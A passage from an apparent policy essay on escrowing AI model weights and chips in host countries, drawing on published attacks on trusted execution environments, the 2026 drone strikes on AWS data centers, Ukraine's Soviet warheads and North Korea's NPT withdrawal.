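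The host may not be able to use all of that time. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building them locally doesn't guarantee a country control if foreign companies run them. The operator's staff could leave, or shut the systems down remotely before the police cut the connection. Moving the chips to another site may not help either. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, according to Brookings, but a chip with Petrie's off-switch loses its remaining allowance when it loses power.

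The host gains more if its engineers can defeat the lock, but how much more depends on whether they must open the chips one at a time. If they can unlock 20 a day, they will have 1,800 when the last licence lapses and will need 500 days for all 10,000. Some chips will probably break in the process. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips is no longer useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out, so the chips would lose much of their value if the work went slowly. By year six these chips might be too old for frontier development anyway, though they could still run models. A software flaw common to every chip would be far more valuable, because the host could unlock the whole cluster at once and ignore the licences.

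How soon the host state gets the model's weights depends on how they are protected. If the operator keeps an unencrypted copy in the building, the host has the model on the first day. If the only copy is encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere, the file is useless to the host, however long it holds it. A model in use is a harder case, because the hardware must be able to decrypt the weights to run them. Whether the host can extract them then depends on how well the hardware resists physical attack.

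### Trusted hardware on the workbench

Researchers published discouraging evidence in 2025 about trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep data secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. A TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using TEEs so that one country can test another's model without either side learning the other's secrets, but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

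All three attacks required physical access to a server. In Battering RAM, researchers from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. KU Leuven says brief access is enough and that maintenance staff or a government could provide it. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, affected Intel's older protection, SGX. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the hardware cost of the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

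Members of the WireTap team then extended their work to newer machines with TEE.fail, an attack that also requires control of the server's operating system. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, an attacker can use equipment costing under $1,000 to steal keys, including attestation keys, from the latest Intel and AMD protections. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on the Intel or AMD processor next to them, so the researchers could undermine that too.

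Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel acknowledged that the first two methods could expose its attestation keys, but said that a feature of its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the later result does not change its position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide a fix. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports Nvidia's statement that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully addressing attacks on memory would make the machines significantly more expensive to own.

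The companies' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, whose provider guards the building, but in a seizure the people guarding the building are the attackers. Intel advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can prove which machines they control. That proof would let the leader send weights only to a data center it trusts, but the machines could still present the same proof after the police seized them. Somebody would have to remove them from the list of trusted machines immediately.

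A host could also order the operator to attack its own machines instead of seizing them openly. Goodin writes that it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to do this. He also counted more than a dozen organizations that made confusing, misleading or false claims about what their TEEs protect. An escrow agreement should therefore specify the attacks a device must withstand instead of relying on the TEE label.

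The researchers' results show that an AI chip with only the commercial protections of 2025 would protect a locked model poorly. The attackers were university teams with cheap equipment, and a host state could spend vastly more. However, none of them attacked an AI escrow or a chip inside a flexHEG enclosure, which is meant to stop people from attaching equipment at all. Some attacks don't need physical access. In 2026 researchers described a flaw in AMD's protections that allows such an attack, according to Tom's Hardware. Manufacturers can often repair software flaws with an update, but after a seizure the host state decides whether to install it.

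### One device for the model, thousands for the cluster

As with factory inspections, a lock that protects a cluster fairly well can protect a model very badly. Suppose the engineers succeed with only 1% of the chips they open and ruin the rest. If they work through all 10,000, they end up with about 100 usable chips, which is a miserable return on a seizure. But if every chip contains a key to the same model, they need only one success. The chance of at least one in 300 attempts is

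1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Once the host breaks into one chip that can decrypt the model, it can copy the weights and run them on any chips it likes. Better locks offer limited protection because even a one-in-a-thousand success rate would give the host a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 3,000 attempts. To keep the model safe, the designers have to limit how many chips can decrypt it or make sure the host fails on every one.

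A stolen attestation key can put other data centers at risk. If the group ran the same model at a second site abroad, the host could use the key to pass off an ordinary computer as an approved machine and get that site to send it the weights. A government could do much the same by forcing a chipmaker to vouch for a fake chip.

Splitting the model over many chips would be a partial defense, because each chip would hold only a piece. The host would have to succeed against several chips, so its odds of getting the whole model would fall quickly. But it could try any chip in the cluster, and it could reload the encrypted model onto different chips if the approved software allowed this. Limiting how often the chips can load the model would prevent such reloading, but it would also make ordinary repairs harder for the group.

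### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for AI agreements does not have to be unbreakable, and that the right standard depends on the attacker. He divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors, who want to avoid license fees or reporting rules, mostly look for weaknesses in the software, and he thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with them. Well-resourced private groups in permissive countries can also attack the hardware, but only selectively. Ansari suspects that the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch have too few transistors for good defenses against this tier.

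The third tier is states, which have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and alter its circuits. Ansari doesn't think this would unlock many chips, since doing it to thousands of them one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. He thinks the more serious risk is that a state might corrupt the design or the factory, which would put the same back door in every chip of a production run.

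For the first two tiers, he wants breaking the lock to cost more than complying. For states, he would settle for inspectors being able to find out later that a state had attacked its own chips, as nuclear inspectors do when someone breaks a seal. This seems right for limits on computing power, because training a forbidden model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to notice and other governments time to respond.

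The standard is much weaker for an escrowed model. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes less than 14 minutes. An inspector who arrives a month later and finds a drilled enclosure can prove that somebody broke the agreement, but cannot get the weights back. The evidence may still deter a host that fears sanctions or would forfeit collateral, but it is less likely to deter one that expects the model to make it powerful enough to ignore those penalties.

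Evidence of tampering is most useful against a host that attacks a few devices while pretending to honor the agreement. An open seizure is obvious without it. Even a secret attack might leave no evidence, since KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can work without a trace. An enclosure would make that harder, but Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated. They suggest having each chip regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it. That would shorten the delay before inspectors learn of an attack from months to perhaps hours, which is still too slow to stop someone from copying a file.

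### Hardware that erases itself

If evidence of tampering would come too late, the device has to act before the attacker reaches the secret. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conducting mesh in the walls. A drill or probe that disturbs the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device erases its keys. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps them working if the attacker cuts the power.

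Another design needs no battery because it derives the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer derive the correct key. Petrie and Aarne note that generating this key might take seconds, so the device may also need active sensors that respond within milliseconds.

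Erasing keys protects a secret but does not necessarily stop someone from using the chip afterwards, so Petrie and Aarne also consider destroying the chip. They mention two methods besides the capacitors. The manufacturer can build in thousands or millions of tiny switches that close permanently when the alarm goes off, leaving the chip unable to work. A more experimental method is to put a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns through important parts.

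Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American certification against physical attack, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They found no public report that anyone had broken these devices, although someone did break an older IBM device. The devices protect small processors that handle keys. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or coolant through without giving an attacker a way in.

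Maintenance is another difficulty. One enclosure around a rack of 72 chips would be easier to design than 72 small ones. But if each chip had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, there would be a 77% chance that at least one failed. Somebody would have to open the enclosure to repair the chip, or the operator would need enough spare chips to leave the broken ones inside.

False alarms are more dangerous for keys than for chips. If each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of erasing itself by mistake, about 50 of the 10,000 chips would be gone by year five, which the group could tolerate. But if a single device held the only copy of the key, there would be a 0.5% chance over the same period of losing it and ending the whole escrow. Splitting the key into five shares on separate devices, with any three enough to recover it, would cut the chance of losing too many to roughly one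 in a million, as long as the false alarms are independent.

But a state can trigger the alarms on purpose, and then they are not independent. Self-erasing hardware prevents early opening by erasing its key share, which also prevents delivery. The leader could therefore block delivery by bribing a technician to drill a hole in the enclosure. The escrow would then still work only if enough other key shares are in other countries.

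The leader and the group would also disagree about whether the chips should erase only their keys or destroy themselves. The leader would prefer destruction, since it denies the host everything. But if the host gave up the building after a month of negotiations, chips that had erased their keys could in principle receive new ones, whereas burned chips would be scrap. Even intact chips might not be much use to the group, because the host could have tampered with them before returning them, and Petrie and Aarne warn against reusing a chip after possible tampering.

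### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

An attacker that only wants to stop delivery doesn't need to enter the building. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers. According to Fortune (2026), drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone damaged the third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

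AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centers meant to keep a local failure from spreading. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE region offline. It cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a broken cable, but much less well against a state that can choose several targets on the same day.

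Amazon soon expected a long recovery because of the nature of the physical damage, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By 3 March, AWS had fully restored three services, but more than a dozen others were still disrupted, Moho Amer reported in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Three weeks later, drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again. On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, Amazon still expected to need several months to restore operations in both countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

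Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon was helping customers move to its servers in other parts of the world. They could move because their software could run elsewhere and Amazon had spare machines. Encrypted weights are even easier to protect, because the leader can store copies on other continents beforehand.

Escrowed computing capacity has no such backup, because a chip is in only one place. If the group's 10,000 chips were spread evenly over three sites and an attack disabled two, the group would lose two thirds of its computing power until somebody repaired the buildings or supplied new chips. A promise of computing power therefore has to state who replaces destroyed hardware. Otherwise, the leader could claim that it had already met its obligations and was not responsible for the war.

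Cutting the power might be enough to stop delivery. Brookings notes that disabling transformers, generators or cooling systems can take large clusters offline. A long outage is a particular danger for self-erasing devices because their batteries may run down. A device that erases its keys when the battery runs down could turn a power cut into a permanent loss, while one that doesn't would leave the keys unguarded. The drones damaged sites in both the UAE and Bahrain in one day, so key shares should not all be in the same region, even if they are in different countries.

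Iran had not promised anyone computing power, and these were commercial data centers, so the strikes are not evidence of how a party to an escrow would behave. They show that a host's neutrality towards the leader and the group would not protect a data center from some other country. If Iran's stated reason for hitting the Bahrain site was genuine, it seems unwise to put an escrow vault in a building used for military work.

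### Risks that come with the host

Brookings published its paper five months after the strikes, while the United States was considering how much of its most advanced AI infrastructure to allow abroad. In May 2025, President Trump had announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The paper covers the issue from the owner's perspective, which in the running example is close to the leader's if the leader keeps chips abroad as collateral. It is a scoping paper, so it lists risks without yet estimating their likelihood, and it received funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

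The list includes theft, sabotage and legal orders like those Lavabit and Apple received. Brookings adds that even close allies' legal systems don't always match American interests. A host country might therefore obtain through its courts what the police in the example took by force, leaving the owner to claim compensation under an investment treaty.

A host can also gain leverage without seizing the data center. Data centers are expensive to build and hard to relocate, so the host can press the owner for concessions during a diplomatic dispute. This would be a particular problem for chips held as collateral. If the leader kept a large share of its chips in one country, that country could threaten to declare a breach whenever it wanted a concession. Using several hosts, as Harack and colleagues suggest for facilities that check compliance, would weaken the threat, though each site would need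 its own guards, power supply and inspectors.

Brookings treats physical vulnerability as a separate problem because no agreement with the host can guarantee a building's safety. Reinforced construction, underground sites and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. This is a bigger problem for escrowed chips than for escrowed weights, because a host can bury a key share in a small vault, while 10,000 chips need a power supply and a large building that is easy to find.

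## Ukraine's inherited warheads, 1991 to 1996

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine ended up with thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory without seizing any of them, but the codes for the long-range missiles were in Moscow. The group in the running example would similarly have chips on its soil that it could not use for five years. The main difference is that nobody had promised Ukraine that the weapons would ever be unlocked.

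*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) reconstructs the episode from archives and interviews. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles (estimates range from 588 to more than 1,000), and about 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons meant for the battlefield. Only Russia and the United States had larger arsenals.

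### Ukrainian guards and Russian codes

The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned on 25 December 1991 and handed the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018, *Denuclearization Again?*). Yeltsin shared launch authority with the commander of the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. Yeltsin agreed to ask Ukraine's president for permission before any launch, but Russia still physically controlled the launch button (Blair, 1992, *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*).

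Ukraine gradually gained authority over the personnel who worked with the weapons. In April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk claimed "administrative control" of the strategic forces, meaning control of almost everything except the command to fire. Ukraine paid the support staff, controlled their promotions and made them swear allegiance to Ukraine. By mid-1993 the guards at the four central warhead stores had taken the Ukrainian oath, according to Budjeryn, though the top missile commanders remained under the old Soviet oath until early 1994.

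Kravchuk also wanted a way to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. The head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told him that engineers could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's consent. Ukraine later gained a cruder way to block a launch. Blair believed that Kravchuk could cut communications at the rocket army headquarters in Vinnytsia, through which launch orders normally passed, but Moscow could bypass that headquarters in an emergency. Ukraine, which could not fire the missiles itself, therefore could not reliably stop Russia from firing them.

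### What the coded locks could prevent

The American version of these locks is called a permissive action link (PAL). It keeps anyone from releasing or detonating a weapon without a code. The United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, and according to the National Security Archive, American officials originally wanted PALs partly to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces.

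Blair considered the Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power. The general staff in Moscow held the unlock codes for strategic weapons and would send them to the crews only if the political leadership ordered it. Senior commanders could monitor the launchers and quickly disable them electronically. A corps of custodians outside the regular chain of command looked after the warheads in storage.

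However, many cruise missiles and most tactical weapons had their main lock on the container or launcher rather than on the weapon itself, so the lock protected a warhead only while it stayed in that container or on that launcher. The codes also could not stop Ukraine from posting its own guards, turning away inspectors or refusing to let the weapons leave.

Blair wrote that even the better locks could foil attempts to get around them "for only a finite length of time". They were meant to delay a thief until the army regained control, so they are a weak defense against a government that controls the territory.

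### Estimates of the time needed

In 1993 observers disagreed about how long Ukraine would need to gain control of the missiles. Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was trying as hard as it could to break the codes and would succeed in six months to a year. Time's *Arms Control* estimated 12 to 18 months. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought Ukraine might get around the locks quickly if it seized the missiles intact. It would then have to program new targets into the missiles' computers, and he thought the whole job might take several months if Russia did not interfere.

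These figures are guesses, and the Russian officers had a reason to alarm Washington. Separately, Blair thought Ukraine might already have custody of about 670 bomber warheads, though he understood that their Russian locks were intact and that Russia had removed guidance components from the cruise missiles.

Ukraine had exceptional expertise. A complex in Dnipropetrovsk with 55,000 workers had built most of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. But Kataev, a Russian defense-industry official, pointed out in a 1994 memorandum, *About Strategic Nuclear Missiles and Other Weapons in Ukraine*, that about 500 organizations contributed to a typical missile system and only 15–20% of them were in Ukraine. He estimated that Ukraine would need 10 to 15 years and $2–3 billion to produce a missile on its own, and it had no facilities for making or reprocessing warheads.

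Writers still disagree about whether Ukraine could have become a nuclear power. The Cato Institute argues that the arsenal could not have served as a deterrent, because Ukraine lacked launch control and could not have maintained the weapons safely even if it had gained that control. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* claims that newly found archival records contradict the claim that Ukraine lacked the technical ability. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Budjeryn's middle position, which is that Ukraine inherited a large arsenal on missiles built in Ukraine but had neither operational control nor the nuclear fuel cycle needed for an independent program.

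Part of this disagreement comes from conflating getting a few missiles to work with maintaining an arsenal. Ukraine may have been able to get some of the missiles it had built working within a year or two, but it did not have the industry to keep an arsenal working for decades.

### Why Ukraine gave the warheads up

Upkeep was the most pressing technical problem. Soviet warheads contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that helps the explosion along and steadily decays. With the half-life of 12.5 years that Kataev gives, the fraction left after *t* years is

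2^(−*t*/12.5),

or about 51% after 12 years, when he says the tritium had to be replaced. Some of the plutonium also turned into americium, whose radiation made old warheads increasingly dangerous to handle. Kataev put the permitted lifespan at 12 years and said the warheads still in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old. That left them at most four to seven years.

Each side blamed the other for poor maintenance. Yuri Kostenko, the Ukrainian minister who led parliament's work on disarmament, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia had stopped servicing the missiles and warheads to put pressure on Ukraine. Time reported that Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles. Either way, Ukraine depended on Russian specialists to keep the warheads safe. Kataev thought Russia should stop asking for the warheads, because he expected that Ukraine would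 eventually ask Russia to take them and would have to pay for the transfer.

But in July 1990, before it was independent and well before anyone argued about upkeep, Ukraine had announced that it wanted to be free of nuclear weapons. Budjeryn gives two main reasons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and supporters of independence realized that the weapons would tie Ukraine to Moscow's command system. Even Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired general and one of the few politicians who openly wanted a nuclear deterrent, thought Ukraine could keep one only in close cooperation with Russia.

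After independence, Ukrainian politicians became less willing to give up the weapons for nothing. Some wanted to keep the 46 newest missiles, which Ukraine had built itself, as a temporary hedge against Russia. The government claimed to own the warheads' components and wanted compensation and security guarantees. The United States and its allies had made diplomatic recognition conditional on a pledge to disarm and join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign ministry warned the country's leaders that keeping the weapons would violate international rules. The economy was also collapsing, and Ukraine needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence.

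On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for elimination. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) explains that Ukraine would receive in return security assurances and compensation for the commercial value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. Russia agreed to pay in fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants, with the United States covering the cost. *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (National Security Archive, 2024) also lists forgiveness of oil and gas debts among the things Ukraine received. Ukraine's parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994, and the last warheads left in May 1996.

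### Did the locks matter?

The locks may have given the parties time to strike this bargain. If Ukraine had been able to fire the missiles in December 1991, Russia might have attacked before anyone could negotiate. Moscow had hinted to the United States that it might use force to keep Ukraine from gaining control, according to Time's *Arms Control*. Because the codes were in Moscow, Russia did not have to decide immediately whether to attack. Blair's estimate of several months assumed that Russia would stand by while Ukrainian engineers worked on the missiles. The locks may therefore have been strong enough because Russia could respond before an attempt to bypass them succeeded.

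The other reading is that the locks mattered little, because Ukraine's leaders never seriously wanted their own arsenal. The tactical weapons support this view, since most had the weaker locks yet they left first. Kravchuk halted the shipments in February 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. He resumed them in April after Yeltsin agreed to a verification procedure, and they were complete by the June deadline. The chain of command probably helped the removal more than the locks did. A Ukrainian quoted by RFE/RL recalled that some military units were still directly linked to Moscow and that officers simply followed orders to send the weapons away.

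Belarus also had Soviet strategic missiles that it could not launch, but it voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1993 without first demanding compensation or guarantees. Its leaders trusted Russia more than Ukraine's did. The locks cannot explain why Ukraine bargained for two years while Belarus hardly bargained.

Politics seems to have decided whether Ukraine would disarm, but the locks affected how it could bargain. Because Ukraine had the warheads but not the codes, it could claim to own the warheads and still insist that it was not a nuclear power. In December 1992 its foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine had refrained from seeking control of the explosive devices. That would have been much harder to believe if Ukrainian officers had been able to launch the weapons.

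The Trilateral Statement came 25 months after the Soviet Union broke up, longer than any estimate of the time needed to defeat the locks. If Ukraine had made an all-out attempt from the start and Russia had not intervened, the locks might well have failed before the deal. Budjeryn found no sign that Ukraine made such an attempt. At the first high-level meeting on nuclear policy, in April 1992, officials mostly discussed how to disarm safely. The case is therefore weak evidence about the strength of the locks, unlike the published attacks on trusted hardware, where researchers tried to break in and succeeded.

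Ukraine's case is evidence that locked hardware can be worth a lot to the state that holds it. Ukraine could not use the missiles, but it could refuse to hand them over, and the American–Soviet strategic arms reduction treaty could not take effect without access to its territory. A state hosting locked AI chips could likewise offer to return them in exchange for money, electricity or earlier access to the next generation of chips.

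### Why a locked model is different

Ukraine's position weakened over time because the warheads were decaying and only Russia could service them. Locked AI chips are somewhat similar, since they become outdated and may need signed updates. An encrypted model needs no such upkeep. If the group stored the file carefully, it could decrypt the file 20 years later and get exactly the weights the leader put in. The model might be obsolete by then, but it would not have decayed, so Kataev's advice to wait until the other side begged for help would not work.

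Breaking the lock on an AI model would also achieve more than breaking the lock on a warhead. If Ukrainian engineers had got around the lock on one warhead, they would have had one usable warhead and still needed something to deliver it. A state that decrypts a model once can make perfect copies and needs only chips to run them. Its engineers could also work on a copy of the encrypted file anywhere, whereas Ukraine's missiles were in silos whose locations Russian officers knew.

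The Ukrainian solution would be hard to repeat with a model. Once a warhead was on a train to Russia, Ukraine no longer had it, and both sides could count what was left. The group could return an encrypted file and secretly keep another copy, so the leader would have to rely on the custodians to destroy their key shares. Chips are much more like warheads, because the leader can count them when they are returned.

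### The promise Ukraine got in exchange

On 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three promised to respect Ukraine's territorial integrity and not to use or threaten force against it, largely repeating earlier commitments. All four agreed to consult one another if a problem arose. Ukraine had wanted security guarantees, but the United States would offer only "assurances". The Ukrainian and Russian texts still use the word for guarantees.

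Ukraine first invoked that clause in March 2014, while Russian troops were taking over Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula, then began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Polskie Radio (2025) judges that the other signatories did not do enough to stop it. The Kyiv Independent reports that Kostenko, the former minister, now calls handing the weapons to Russia a fatal mistake.

Keeping the warheads would not necessarily have prevented the war. According to Kataev's figures, all of them would have passed their permitted lifespan by about 2001, 13 years before Russia took Crimea. To have a working deterrent in 2014, Ukraine would have needed to build the industry it lacked in the 1990s, probably under sanctions and against Russian opposition.

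The breach does show the danger of delivering everything at once in exchange for a promise with no end date. By 1996 Ukraine had given up the warheads for good, while Russia had to keep its word under every later government. The president who broke the promise was not the one who had made it, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Russia had also put up no collateral to forfeit if it invaded.

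Ukraine's leaders knew the assurances were weak. When parliament approved joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared that it would treat the use of force against Ukraine by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances" that jeopardized the country's supreme interests. Those words come from the treaty's withdrawal clause, so they preserved a legal argument for leaving, but by 2014 Ukraine no longer had any warheads.

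## Withdrawal from the treaty: North Korea and AI chips

The withdrawal clause that Ukraine's parliament quoted in 1994 lets a state leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after three months' notice. North Korea is the only country that has used it. When it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it had already cut the seals on its stored nuclear fuel and expelled the inspectors, so leaving the treaty gave it no physical access that it didn't already have.

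Withdrawing from a treaty ends a state's future duties under it, but does not decrypt a file or unlock a chip. However, an escrow may depend on people and services that the treaty provides, such as inspectors who check enclosures, officials who certify that the group has kept its promises, or governments that sign new firmware every three months. If those disappear with the treaty, withdrawal can leave a lock unguarded or stuck closed.

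### What the law says about leaving

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe the events, but nobody has to agree with the description. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same test with 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

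The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 54 lets a state leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General took the view that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant.

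An escrow treaty without an exit clause would put a departing leader in breach of the law, which would help a group justify sanctions. But few governments would sign a treaty about powerful AI that they could never leave. The rule in Article 55 may be more useful. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, so if several states remained after the leader left, the custodians could continue to take instructions from them.

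Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from performing the treaty but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the withdrawal. If the leader in the running example withdraws in year four, after the group has held back its own AI development for four years, the leader could plausibly argue that delivery in year five is a future duty that no longer applies. The group could just as plausibly reply that it has already earned its right to the model.

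Article 70 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise, so the drafters could avoid this dispute by writing that the duty to deliver survives withdrawal, as many investment treaties do for existing investments. They could also make the group the owner of the chips and the encrypted copy from the first day. I expect ownership to be the stronger protection, because foreign custodians would then hold the group's property, and courts in the custodians' countries might protect it.

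### Which parts of the escrow survive

Suppose a neutral organization holds enough key shares to open the file, and the extra chips are on the group's soil.

| Part of the escrow | If the leader leaves in year four | If the group leaves in year four |
|---|---|---|
| Release date in the firmware | The chips unlock on time, if their firmware is still valid | The same |
| Firmware updates | They stop if the leader's signature is essential | They stop if the other signers refuse to continue |
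| Key shares | The organization can still release them | The organization must decide whether the group still qualifies |
| Inspections of the chips | They can continue if other parties run them | The group can send the inspectors home |

A release date in the firmware protects the group if the leader leaves the treaty. But the group could also withdraw in year four, start building the rival model it had promised not to build, and still get its extra chips a year later. The leader will therefore want the chips to check that the group is still a member.

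The chips would have to require proof of membership before they unlock. If they instead unlocked by default unless a neutral body sent them a signed message that the group had left, the group could block that message, just as it could block an order to switch the chips off. But a leader that wanted to prevent delivery could put pressure on whoever issued the proof.

### North Korea's seals

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon and the nearby plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. In return it would get fuel oil and two power reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in a storage pond at the site. The IAEA put seals and cameras on the frozen facilities and kept inspectors there. The rods were eventually supposed to go somewhere North Korea could not reprocess them, but this never happened.

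The deal began to collapse in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment program. The oil shipments stopped, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. When the agency proposed talks instead, North Korean workers began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras themselves on 21 December. They soon did the same at the fuel rod pond and the reprocessing plant. On 27 December the government ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.

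On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It had first given notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, but had suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of that period remained. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and the NPT's members have never formally settled the country's status.

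At the time, North Korea said it did not intend to build nuclear weapons. Later that year it said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited in January 2004 and found the pond empty. The rods probably contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps half a dozen bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

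The tamper-evident seals worked as intended. For eight years they helped inspectors confirm that nobody had moved the rods. When North Korea broke the seals, the IAEA reported it almost immediately, about six months before North Korea, by its own account, finished reprocessing. This was a more useful warning than the formal notice of withdrawal, which gave other states only one day.

But anyone with a pair of cutters could quickly break the seals, and the governments that received the warning had not agreed how to respond. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only after the 2006 nuclear test. Factors unrelated to the inspection system may partly explain the delay, since the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and North Korea's artillery threatened Seoul. After the inspectors left, outsiders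 had to rely on satellites, North Korean statements and an occasional visitor.

If the group's chips had only seals, the leader would quickly learn that the group had broken in, and would then face the same question of how to respond. If the chips also needed renewals from abroad, the leader and the other signers could stop renewing them without sending troops, which would give the leader an advantage over the governments of 2003.

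### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Iran has remained in the NPT, but inspectors have lost track of its most sensitive nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not hit, according to an IAEA statement (2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

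The main concern is the highly enriched uranium that Kazakhstan has offered to take. The IAEA last located it at the bombed sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed to it before the 2025 war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

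In North Korea, a cut seal clearly showed that the government had decided to end the freeze. In Iran, inspectors lost access after an attack by other states, and the government has since refused to let them back in. Nobody outside the country can be sure whether the uranium is under rubble or somewhere else. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, but this does not show where the uranium is. Copying an encrypted file would be even harder to notice from outside than moving uranium.

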